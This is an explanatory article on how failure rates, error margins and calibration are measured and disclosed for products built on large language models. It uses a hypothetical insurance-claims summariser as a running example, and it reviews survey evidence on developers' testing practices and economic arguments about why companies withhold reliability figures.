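# Error margins and reliability disclosure for products built on large language models

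## What failure rates and error margins are

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, how a text will continue. Companies build chatbots, coding agents and document tools on LLMs, and all of these products make some mistakes. A failure is an output or action that violates the written requirements for the product. The failure rate is the share of outputs or tasks in a stated population that fail. Nobody can check every output, so developers estimate the rate from a sample. The estimate has an error margin, which is a range around the measured rate that expresses its uncertainty.

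In a hypothetical example, a product reads the file on an insurance claim and writes a short summary for the claims handler. Experts compare 400 sampled summaries with the files and find 20 failures, such as a wrong date of loss or a missing exclusion, so the measured failure rate is 5%. If the summaries are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.3% to 7.6%, or 33 to 76 failures per thousand summaries.

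### What the interval means and what it leaves out

A confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies. If many teams each drew their own 400 summaries from the same product and computed a 95% interval in the same way, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true failure rate. The 95% describes the method. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists most people's interpretation as an error: that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between the limits of one particular interval. Calculating a range with that meaning requires further assumptions about which rates were plausible before anyone looked at the data.

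Under ideal conditions, a second study of the same size has only about an 83% chance, not 95%, of producing an estimate inside the first study's 95% interval. A buyer who repeats a vendor's test on 400 summaries and measures an 8% failure rate has therefore not shown that the vendor's 5% was false.

*Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* (2019) proposes calling a confidence interval a "compatibility interval". In the claims example, true rates from 3.3% to 7.6% are reasonably compatible with 20 failures in 400, provided the assumptions behind the calculation hold. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a high proportion of study participants still overstate how certain it is that an interval contains the true value.

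The proviso about assumptions matters because the interval accounts only for the chance involved in which 400 summaries were sampled. The sample may have come from a quiet month of motor claims, while the product also handles storm damage. It would then miss part of the operational profile, the mix of tasks, users and conditions in real use. The experts may have overlooked failures. All 20 failures may trace back to one badly scanned form, in which case the summaries were not independent. Or the vendor may have run three tests and published only the best. Greenland and colleagues warn that such selective reporting removes even the limited meaning an interval has.

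Seryakov's *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About* uses a term from physics, systematic uncertainty, for such hidden biases in a study's design. A larger sample does not remove them. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt, changing a setting or switching the LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's outputs) can change results enough to reverse a ranking. Standard intervals don't account for this variation, and as the data grow, they get narrower and miss the true value more often. In the claims example, a hundred times as many summaries with the same 5% rate would shrink the interval to about 4.8% to 5.2%. If a different but equally sensible grading prompt would have given 6%, that interval excludes it, even though the choice between the prompts was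 arbitrary.

A single failure rate also does not measure harm. A misspelt street name and a wrong payout limit each count as one failure unless the developer sorts failures into severity classes based on the harm they could do.

### Confidence in a single answer, and uptime

Two other percentages often pass for a failure rate or its error margin.

| Quantity | The question behind it | In the claims example |
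|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | How often is a summary wrong? | 20 in 400, or 5% |
| Error margin | How far off could that measurement be? | About 3.3% to 7.6% |
| Stated confidence | What probability does the model attach to this one answer? | A percentage beside a single summary |
| Uptime | Does the service respond at all? | The share of time in which a request brings back some summary, right or wrong |

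A model will readily state how likely its answer is to be right. If the model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it marks as 90% likely to be right are right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, compared a model's confidence with its results. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to be within its reach, and state a probability of success for each. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly posed, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%, with a 95% interval of 5.5% to 18.5%.

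That interval shows how precisely the study measured the success rate. It doesn't apply to the 61.7%, which came from the model. The stated probabilities were still somewhat useful for ranking problems, because a solved problem had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

Research mathematics is an extreme case, and the model used its own forecasts to choose the problems, so we shouldn't expect a gap that large on insurance claims. The error may even go in the other direction. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a study whose plan was registered in advance, found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

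Accuracy is also a poor guide to calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored the squared gap between stated probability and outcome. Its headline finding, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, is weak because the two models concerned tied to three decimal places. The firmer result is that five of the 15 scored worse than a system that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. A vendor that prints "95% confident" beside each claim summary has therefore not disclosed a 5% failure rate, and someone has to check the summaries to find the actual rate.

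Uptime is the reliability figure that LLM companies routinely publish. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, posts it on a public status page. On 26 August 2026, uptime over the previous 90 days was 99.36% for the claude.ai chatbot and 99.46% for the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. The first figure is equivalent to about 14 hours of outage.

The term "error rate" can be confusing in cloud contracts because it may refer to server faults rather than wrong answers. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Platform Service Level Agreement (SLA)* defines "Error Rate" as the share of valid requests that return HTTP status 500 or 503, which indicate a server fault or an unavailable service. A summary with the wrong payout limit counts as a success under this definition, so a service could meet its monthly uptime commitment even if every summary were wrong. Google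 Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* sets the threshold for downtime at a server-side error rate above five percent, a figure unrelated to the 5% of wrong summaries in the example.

### Why the same request can bring different answers

Ordinary software usually returns the same output for the same input. LLM products often do not, mainly because they are designed to include randomness. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, or fragment of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable.

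In practice, setting a model's temperature to zero usually does not make its answers identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from an AI company, describes a test in which an open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

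The cause is that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds up long lists of numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a very slightly different sum. Where two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers came out the same, but the software ran more slowly. A test job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 42 seconds with the faster of their two repeatable versions.

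The claims product might therefore summarise a file correctly on Monday and drop the exclusion on Tuesday. If experts reran the same 400 files, they could count a few more or fewer than 20 failures, even with the product unchanged. Evaluators often treat a model as though it gave one fixed answer per question. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* attributes unstable benchmarks and unreliable comparisons to this habit. Consistency is how far a product gives the same result when the same task is run again. It is separate from correctness, because a product can give the same wrong result every time.

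### A model's score is not the product's failure rate

Model developers publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. These scores don't give the failure rate of a product built on the model. If the model underlying the claims product gets 95% on a reading test, the maker can't conclude that the product fails about 5% of the time, because the model is only one part of it. Other software turns scanned letters into text, retrieves the relevant policy wording, combines both with instructions in a prompt, sends the prompt to the model, trims the reply and displays it. If the retrieval step fetches last year's policy, the summary will be wrong even if the model reads flawlessly.

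Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, once through the API and once through the chat website. Accuracy through the API was 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and answers were more consistent across repeated runs (96.9% against 94.8%). The gap varied widely: GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on the website on one benchmark, while some systems did better on the website on some tests. Imitating the websites' hidden instructions through the API did not close the accuracy gap. The researchers could not confirm that each website ran exactly the same version of the model as the API, so part of the difference may come from the models themselves. They had turned off memory, as well as web search and other tools where the product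 allowed it, so the gap appeared even with many of the products' added features off.

The evidence is more mixed for coding agents. The software around the model, known as the harness or scaffold, supplies the instructions and tools and controls what the model sees. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same set of programming tasks, 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that almost all such comparisons rely on single runs. They ran seven models in three harnesses, then repeated runs without changing anything. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness.

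That result weakens the claim that harnesses routinely transform performance. A borrowed score is still unreliable, though, because Liu and Han also found large effects for particular pairings of harness and model. One harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not continue replies that had hit a length limit, but beat a rival by 14 points with another model. Developers can't predict from a model's name how much the surrounding software will matter, so they find out by testing the assembled product on the work it will do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes tests of general abilities, but it also calls it "absolutely critical" to evaluate a deployed system on its actual workflows. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) asks that reports separate claims about models from claims about systems, and list the tools, retrieval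 and prompts behind a score.

### Disclaimers and disclosures

Most users of LLM products have seen a warning about errors. As of September 2026, ChatGPT's read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", and those of Claude and Gemini were similar (Lefkowitz, 2026, *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*). Lefkowitz, a software developer, complains that the small grey text shifts responsibility onto users without giving them tools for checking or indicating which information is "important".

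A sentence like that is a disclaimer. It is equally true of a product that fails once in ten thousand tasks and one that fails once in three, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. A disclosure gives facts that could have been different. For the claims product, a minimal disclosure might read: "Experts found failures in 20 of 400 summaries (5%; 95% interval 3.3% to 7.6%)." A reliability statement is a full, published disclosure of a product's failure rates, their error margins, how the developer measured them and where they apply.

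Evidence on how people react to warnings somewhat supports giving specifics. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on whether users notice false output and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the experiments, by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard ChatGPT warning made no difference to how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, and Cabrera and colleagues found that they helped people catch errors in three different kinds of task. General warnings may work poorly partly because they are repetitive. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) notes that the same standard text appears under every kind of answer.

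The evidence against disclaimers is not conclusive, though. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports experiments in which a warning reduced people's uptake of an AI system's biased recommendations. Blanchard and colleagues describe the evidence for targeted information as promising but limited. Disclosure is also useful regardless of how users react to it, because other people need the number for their own decisions.

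An insurance company deciding whether to adopt the claims product has to budget for checking, and 76 failures per thousand summaries may require a different process from 33. Future Ethics, a research lab, concludes from a February 2026 report on AI evaluation by the US standards institute NIST that procurement teams need to know whether a score holds beyond the test questions and how uncertain it is. The buyer will also want the residual failure rate, which is the rate left in finished work after people have checked and corrected it. Claims handlers, who do the checking, benefit most from a breakdown by type of claim, so they know where to look hardest.

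The claimant is in a worse position than either, because someone whose payout shrinks when a summary leaves out a clause never saw the product or the warning in grey text beneath it. If the claimant seeks redress, a general warning may not protect the company much. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website.

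Liability insurers, who would cover the vendor or the buyer against the cost of such errors, need a failure rate to set a premium, and a cautious insurer would use the upper end of the interval. Regulators also need the margin to judge whether a product complies with a limit. If a rule allowed at most 6% of summaries to fail, the claims product's measured 5% would appear to comply, but with a sample of 400, the true rate could still be 7%.

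## What developers measure and what they publish

A buyer or regulator can use a product's failure rate only if the developer has measured it and released the result. Some researchers have asked teams how they test their products, and others have searched companies' public documents for test results. Their evidence suggests that many teams never run a test that would produce a failure rate, and that companies with results leave out much of what a reader needs to interpret them. None of these studies measures products' failure rates directly or counts how many developers know their own.

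### How teams test their products

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are LLM products that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as search engines or databases. Between April and November 2025, they collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents and kept the 86 that concerned a system in production or a pilot. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 such systems.

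Pan and colleagues report that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. Every survey question was optional, and only 31 people answered this one. They could choose several methods, and 23 (74%) said that people check the outputs, 16 said they use an LLM judge and 13 said they use fixed rules. A 95% interval for the 74%, calculated as in the claims example, runs from about 57% to 86%. Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks and from events for agent builders. Pan and colleagues offer their findings as qualitative evidence rather than "fixed prevalence estimates".

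Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live product and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Of the other five, one wrote its benchmark from scratch with answers from experts, and four assembled theirs from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

In some of these products, the agent suggests an action and an expert approves it. The expert may stop a failure from doing harm, but the team learns the failure rate only if someone records how many suggestions the expert saw and how many were bad. In the invented claims example, handlers could correct faulty summaries for a year without the vendor finding out whether they had corrected 3% or 8% of all summaries.

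Some teams already collect most of the data they would need to estimate a failure rate. One of the 20 teams builds an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurers' approval for treatment. An LLM judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. If the team counted the failures in both groups and weighted each group's failure rate by the group's size, it could estimate the failure rate for the whole product.

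### Judging by feel

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, looked at a wider range of products. Between February and May 2025, they interviewed 19 people who work on LLM products in fields such as healthcare, law and education, most of them using models that other companies supply. The researchers identified ten evaluation practices. Some are ways of testing, some are ways of deciding what to test, and some are office work, such as persuading managers to pay for testing at all.

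Twelve of the 19 interview participants described "vibe checks", which means trying the product and judging by feel whether its answers are good. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 worked with subject experts and 13 had tried automated tests. One participant called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their product. Only six described writing down and sharing their evaluation methods. These numbers count the participants who mentioned each practice, so they don't show how common it is in the industry.

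User feedback often comes from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and several participants doubted its value. One who worked on legal research pointed out that a click doesn't identify which of many specific ways an answer went wrong. The clicks are also a poor basis for a failure rate, because the people who click are not a random sample of users, and a claims handler who doesn't notice a missing exclusion has no reason to press thumbs-down.

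Even with good data, teams often could not turn test results into improvements. Seventeen of the 19 participants described this problem, which van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. A low score alone does not show whether the cause is the prompt, the retrieval step, the model or some combination. One participant, whose team measured groundedness (how far an answer rests on the documents supplied to the model), asked, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" Nobody would say whether a bad enough score would lead the company to withdraw the product.

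This gap weakens the case for measuring. A team that doesn't know what it would do differently at 3% and at 8% has little reason to pay experts for a precise figure. The buyer needs that figure but doesn't decide what to test.

Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary response to how LLMs behave. They argue that users can legitimately disagree about what a good answer is, and that teams often have no agreed set of correct answers to test against. This argument is persuasive for one product in their study, a creative writing assistant whose designer read lines aloud to hear whether they sounded like the character. It is less persuasive for a claims summary, because the date of loss is either right or wrong.

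Developers can also quantify subjective judgements. The same designer scored each version out of ten in a large spreadsheet. An informal check can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought of, but not how often it occurs, because the tester chose the inputs by hand instead of sampling them from real use.

### Large companies and start-ups

Nahar and colleagues studied teams at Microsoft that were adding LLMs to software, drawing on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. According to a summary by Van der Maden and colleagues, the teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing. Only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, and 46.5% reported choosing their metrics ad hoc.

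The evidence on small companies comes from *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed firms connected with a start-up accelerator between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 50 firms invited, 27 responded. The survey's categories show that few of these companies could have produced a failure rate.

| How the company evaluates its product | Companies (of 27) | What this could reveal about the failure rate |
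|---|---|---|
| No explicit criteria | 7 | Nothing, because nobody has defined a failure |
| A small set of "golden" examples, inspected by hand | 9 | Some kinds of failure, but at best a very rough rate |
| A structured test set with automated evaluation | 3 | A rate for the tasks in the set |
| A/B tests that feed back into development | 6 | Which version does better with users, but not how often either one fails |

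The published breakdown doesn't show which category the other two companies belong to. At 19 of the 27 companies, developers did the testing as a side task, and three companies relied entirely on user feedback after release.

Lu and colleagues also asked companies how confident they were, after each model update or prompt change, that the new version was better. Seventeen companies (63%) had low confidence and two had none. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the 63% is wide, from about 44% to 78%. The companies also came from one accelerator and may not resemble others.

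A company can know its failure rate and still have low confidence in its updates, because comparing two versions is harder than measuring one. If the claims vendor tested 400 summaries from each version and found 20 failures in the old and 16 in the new, it would know both rates reasonably well but couldn't tell whether the update had helped. The answers about methods are stronger evidence that companies don't know their failure rates, since 16 of the 27 either had no criteria or relied on a handful of examples.

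### What companies disclose about their products

Public documents are easier to study than internal practice. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation, websites and published papers for 30 widely used agents, as they stood on 31 December 2025. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. They found published scores on capability benchmarks for nine.

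These figures cover only public information, and companies may have run tests they haven't published. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. About a quarter responded, and only four offered substantive comments. Gaps were most common among agents for business use, the category closest to the claims product. In that category, 66% of the entries on safety were empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

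Safety results also don't measure how often a product makes the ordinary mistakes that matter to a claims department. A safety test might check whether an attacker can trick an agent into leaking data, or whether the agent will help someone build a weapon. An agent could pass all such tests and still put the wrong date of loss in one summary out of ten. The index is therefore good evidence that companies disclose little about testing in general, but only indirect evidence about ordinary mistakes.

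The most detailed public documents are system cards, in which a developer describes the tests it ran on a model or product and the risks it found. Most cover the model alone. Staufer and colleagues found cards specific to the agent for only four agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 of the 30 agents operate at the highest levels of autonomy, and only these four of the 13 have any published safety tests of how the agent behaves.

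Three products that Staufer and colleagues examined closely show how much disclosure varies:

- OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent covers hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, as well as resistance to misuse, fairness and dangerous capabilities. Hallucination tests come closer than the others to measuring ordinary mistakes.
- For Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the search company Perplexity, the researchers found no safety tests of the agent, no outside testing and no benchmark scores.
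- HubSpot, which sells business software, reports that a security firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but gives neither the method nor the results. It also lists certificates of compliance, which mostly concern security and privacy. A wrong payout limit in a summary would not affect them.

OpenAI publishes pages of test results in its system card for ChatGPT Agent, but the warning that ordinary users see in ChatGPT contains no figures. A claims handler is much more likely to read the warning than the card.

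Staufer and colleagues checked whether results exist, but their findings don't cover whether the published rates have error margins or whether the tests resemble customers' work. A full audit of system cards on those two points would fill a large gap in the evidence.

### What model developers disclose

Most products rely on a model from another company, so a product's maker can't disclose more about the model than its developer shares. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 indicators, each covering one kind of information a company could publish. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024.

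That fall is weak evidence of growing secrecy, because the researchers changed how they scored companies. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and nine stayed the same. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team also made several indicators harder to meet, and Stanford University (2025) gave a similar caution when it announced the scores. The list of companies also changed, and two that were scored for the first time, xAI and Midjourney, lowered the average with 14 points each.

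Some of the decline is still real. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025. Six companies with scores in both years lost points, from two for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, although the new indicators account for an unknown part of those losses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports the decline and adds that results on responsible-AI benchmarks are rare for the most advanced models.

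The level of the scores is more informative than the trend. Ten of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, belong to groups that average 36 points or less. Even a high score would not guarantee that a company has published a usable failure rate, because no indicator lists error margins or product failures as its subject. The closest one, "Capabilities evaluation", requires developers to test what their model can do before release and publish the results when it comes out.

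Developers publish many test scores but too little information about them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled 101,955 public results for 5,816 models. They checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric came with the minimum information needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature setting and the maximum answer length. At least one item was missing for 96.5% of the combinations.

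Outside testers disclosed somewhat more than developers. Reuel and colleagues had reports from both the developer and an independent party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The independent reports contained 16.6% of the basic items on average, and the developers' reports contained none.

Readers can seldom compare a developer's score with someone else's, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, Reuel and colleagues found that 94 of 181 groups of scores disagreed by more than their 5% threshold. Some of those disagreements may be due to chance and others to different settings, but the comparison cannot separate the two because it does not account for sampling error. Error margins on the original scores would have helped to distinguish them.

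### How often researchers report uncertainty

Researchers, like companies, often omit error margins. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced new benchmarks for language models. The team started with 46,114 papers, narrowed them down by keyword and with the help of a language model, and had 29 experts read those that remained. Only 16% of the 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

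The 16% includes papers that reported a statistical test but no interval, so the share that printed an interval may be smaller. Practice may have improved since 2024. Two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately across all the questions, so the 16% could be somewhat off. A modest error would not change the conclusion that most benchmark papers gave no indication of how much chance might have affected the scores.

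These academic papers don't directly cover how companies test insurance software, but product makers take both benchmarks and habits from this research. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. A vendor that follows the usual practice will therefore test on something other than its customers' work and report a single percentage.

### Why many teams don't measure

A team has to agree on what a failure is before it can count failures. Thirteen of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had trouble defining what to measure or what would count as good. One described an employer worried about invented facts, a vendor and users who might each care about something else, and engineers concerned with the technical settings. Another team settled on groundedness because colleagues objected to it least. In the claims example, the experts could count 20 failures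 only because someone had already decided that a missing exclusion was a failure.

Expert time is the next obstacle. Pan and colleagues found that teams in regulated fields had no public test data, and that some spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company that adapts its product to each client may need a separate test for each. Software development is easier to test because programmers can run code to see whether it passes its tests. The mistakes of an AI agent used in insurance may be discovered only much later, through a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient.

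*AlphaEval* shows that these difficulties can be overcome. Lu and colleagues worked with seven companies to turn real business requirements into 94 test tasks with explicit grading rules, and ran commercial agents on them. The best combination of agent and model scored 64 out of 100. Average scores ranged from 62 in technology research to 30 in human resources, so the overall score would mislead a buyer in either field. But 94 tasks across six fields are too few to give any one product a narrow error margin, and building the test set still required the companies' experts.

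Frequent model changes make this investment less attractive, because a vendor might spend months measuring the failure rate of a version that is then no longer available. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a proposed reporting standard for LLM tools used in software engineering, warns that a model's behaviour can change under the same name when the provider updates the model or the servers that run it. Pan and colleagues describe teams that kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade would break the product.

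After an update, the claims vendor could still reuse some of this work by running the same 400 files through the new version. Experts would have to grade the new summaries, but they would already have a definition of failure and a list of what each summary should contain. The first measurement takes the most work, which may be why so many teams never do one.

### Why companies leave out what they know

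Once experts have graded the claims vendor's 400 summaries, a simple formula gives the margin of error without any more labelling. The cost of expert labels therefore cannot explain why a company that has tested its product publishes a score without a margin.

Inconvenient software is a slightly better explanation. *evalci* (2026) introduces a free program that takes the table of results from an evaluation and returns confidence intervals. General statistical packages could already calculate them, and every method in the new program is decades old, but developers lacked a tool that could read the output of common evaluation software directly. A small team without a statistician might well have skipped the extra step, but a company that trains its own models could write such a tool quickly.

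A company may also be unsure which interval to publish. If a model answers 150 questions ten times each, the company could count the sample as 150 questions or 1,500 answers. Answers to the same question tend to be similar, so treating all 1,500 as independent makes the margin too narrow. *evalci* cites research in which the correct standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance, was more than three times the usual one. A careful developer might prefer no interval to a misleading one, but it could also explain its calculation in a sentence.

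Habit seems to be a large part of why developers don't publish error margins. In an online discussion about why evaluations of language models so rarely include error bars, a commenter who claimed to work at OpenAI wrote that the company measures them internally. The commenter attributed their absence from its publications to bad convention, laziness and an attempt to write for a worldwide audience. This is a single unverified comment, and it concerns tests of models rather than the failure rates of products, but it is consistent with Bean and colleagues' finding that most benchmark papers also omit uncertainty.

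The missing test settings are better evidence that cost is not the main reason developers don't publish error margins. Whoever runs a test can look up the temperature they used and report it in one line. Yet in Reuel and colleagues' 180 comparisons, the developers' reports left out all of the basic settings. Companies that omit information this easy to report would probably omit error margins even if those cost nothing to produce.

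Model changes are a weak excuse for not publishing failure rates, because benchmark scores also go out of date when the model changes, and developers publish those with every release. Giving a date and version number with each failure rate would solve much of the problem. The *SafeLLM4SE* standard requires both, along with a confidence interval for each main performance measure.

Disclosure is possible for a company that wants it. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency index and disclosed six items that no other company did. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency.

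For start-ups and small product teams, the lack of a definition, the price of expert time and constant updates are enough to explain why no failure rate exists. Large model developers have the staff and data to produce error margins and may already have them, so practical difficulties explain little about why they don't publish any. The remaining explanations are habit and the companies' own interests, including legal risk and competition.

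## Commercial and legal incentives against disclosure

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out a well-known economic argument which implies that companies will publish their failure rates even if no law requires it. A seller with good results will report them, buyers will then think less of the sellers that stay silent, and the best of those will want to report too. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, note that this works only if buyers can verify the information and disclosing it costs little. Most makers of LLM products publish no failure rate, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must not hold for them. Which one fails affects how much a buyer should infer from a vendor's silence.

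### Why silence should not last

Suppose four companies sell software that summarises insurance claims, and their products fail on 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of summaries. Each company knows its own failure rate. Buyers know the four rates but not which company has which, and they pay more for a lower rate.

If nobody publishes, buyers assume that each company has the average error rate of 9%. The companies at 1% and 5% are better than that, so they publish. Buyers then know that the two silent companies average 15%, which makes the company at 10% look worse than it is, so it publishes as well. Only the company at 20% is left, and buyers can work out its rate.

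| Companies still silent | Rate that buyers assume | Companies that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% | 9% | 1% and 5% |
| 10%, 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | None |

Economists call this process unravelling. The company at 10% ends up publishing a rate worse than the market average because it would lose more by staying silent.

Error margins would not stop the process here. The claims vendor's interval runs from 3.3% to 7.6%, so even its upper limit is below the 9% that buyers would otherwise assume. If the company with a 10% error rate had also tested 400 summaries, its interval would run from about 7.4% to 13.3%, still below 15%.

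### When disclosure is costly

Suppose that each percentage point on the assumed failure rate costs a company $10,000 a year in lost income, and that publishing costs $60,000 a year. The company at 1% gains $80,000 in income by publishing, so it publishes. The other three then average about 11.7%, and the claims vendor gains about $67,000 by publishing its 5% rate, so it publishes too. The company at 10% would gain only $50,000, less than publishing costs, so it stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish it from the company at 20%.

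Publishing an error rate that a company has already measured costs almost nothing, so the deterrents that matter are indirect. Jin and colleagues cite theoretical work on two of them. A drug company may keep quiet about possible health risks because it fears lawsuits, and a company with good news may withhold it because disclosing it would make later silence about worse news harder to explain.

That second worry applies well to LLM products, because their makers change models often. If the claims vendor publishes an error rate of 5% in spring and measures 8% after an autumn update, it must either publish the worse figure or stop publishing and hope customers don't notice. A vendor that has never published a rate doesn't face this choice.

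### When buyers can't tell whether a seller has measured

The unravelling argument also assumes that every seller knows its own failure rate. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers have no information, those with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for uninformed sellers.

In a larger hypothetical market of 100 companies, 25 have each of the four failure rates (1%, 5%, 10% and 20%), and only one in five at each rate has measured it. The ten companies that have measured 1% or 5% publish their results. The other 90 stay silent, including 80 that have never measured their rates, which average 9%, and ten that have measured 10% or 20%. The average for the silent group is about 9.7%. If buyers assume that average for any silent company, a company that knows its rate is 10% looks slightly better by not publishing, and one at 20% appears to have less than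 half its actual failure rate.

This describes the market for small companies' LLM products fairly well. Most of the companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed had no test that could give more than a very rough failure rate, so when a start-up doesn't disclose its failure rate, a buyer can reasonably conclude that the start-up doesn't know it. Ignorance is a much less convincing excuse for a large model developer with a testing department.

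Sellers may also avoid measuring quality on purpose. Jin and colleagues mention a 1985 model by Matthews and Postlewaite in which sellers choose not to gather data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. An LLM vendor's measured failure rate might also become evidence in a lawsuit, because it would show that the vendor knew how often its product went wrong. A team that relies on "vibe checks" produces no such record. This doesn't prove that teams avoid measurement for these reasons, since the practical obstacles to measuring would lead to the same behaviour.

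### When buyers don't assume the worst

Jin and colleagues tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory at Harvard Business School with 324 participants, most of them undergraduates. In each round, a computer paired participants and showed one member of each pair, the sender, a secret whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could either report the number truthfully or stay silent, and the other member, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, but senders earned more for high guesses, whatever the true number was. The sender represents a company that knows its product's quality, with 5 as the best.

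According to the theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should report it, and receivers should treat silence as a 1. Senders reported about 95% of the 4s and 5s, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. When the sender was silent, receivers who got no feedback guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average. These guesses were too high, even allowing for the hidden numbers that were above 1, so a sender with a 2 earned more on average by hiding it.

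Feedback corrected the mistake in groups that learned the true number after each of the 45 rounds and switched roles at random. Their average guess when the sender disclosed nothing fell to 1.9, and their behaviour eventually matched the theory. Participants in another group saw only a summary, late in the session, of how often senders had disclosed each number, and their behaviour still didn't fully match the theory.

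Buyers of LLM products rarely get the kind of feedback that worked in the experiment. An insurer that picks a vendor that doesn't disclose its failure rate may need months to discover how many summaries are wrong, and it will probably never learn the failure rates of the vendors it turned down. Unlike the receivers in the experiment, though, an insurer can ask a vendor for its failure rate, and it has far more at stake than a student who earns about $27 for a session. Jin and colleagues warn that the size of the effect may differ outside the laboratory. Their experiment is good evidence that withholding information can be profitable, but it doesn't show how profitable it is in this market.

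### Claims that buyers can't check: Pieces Technologies

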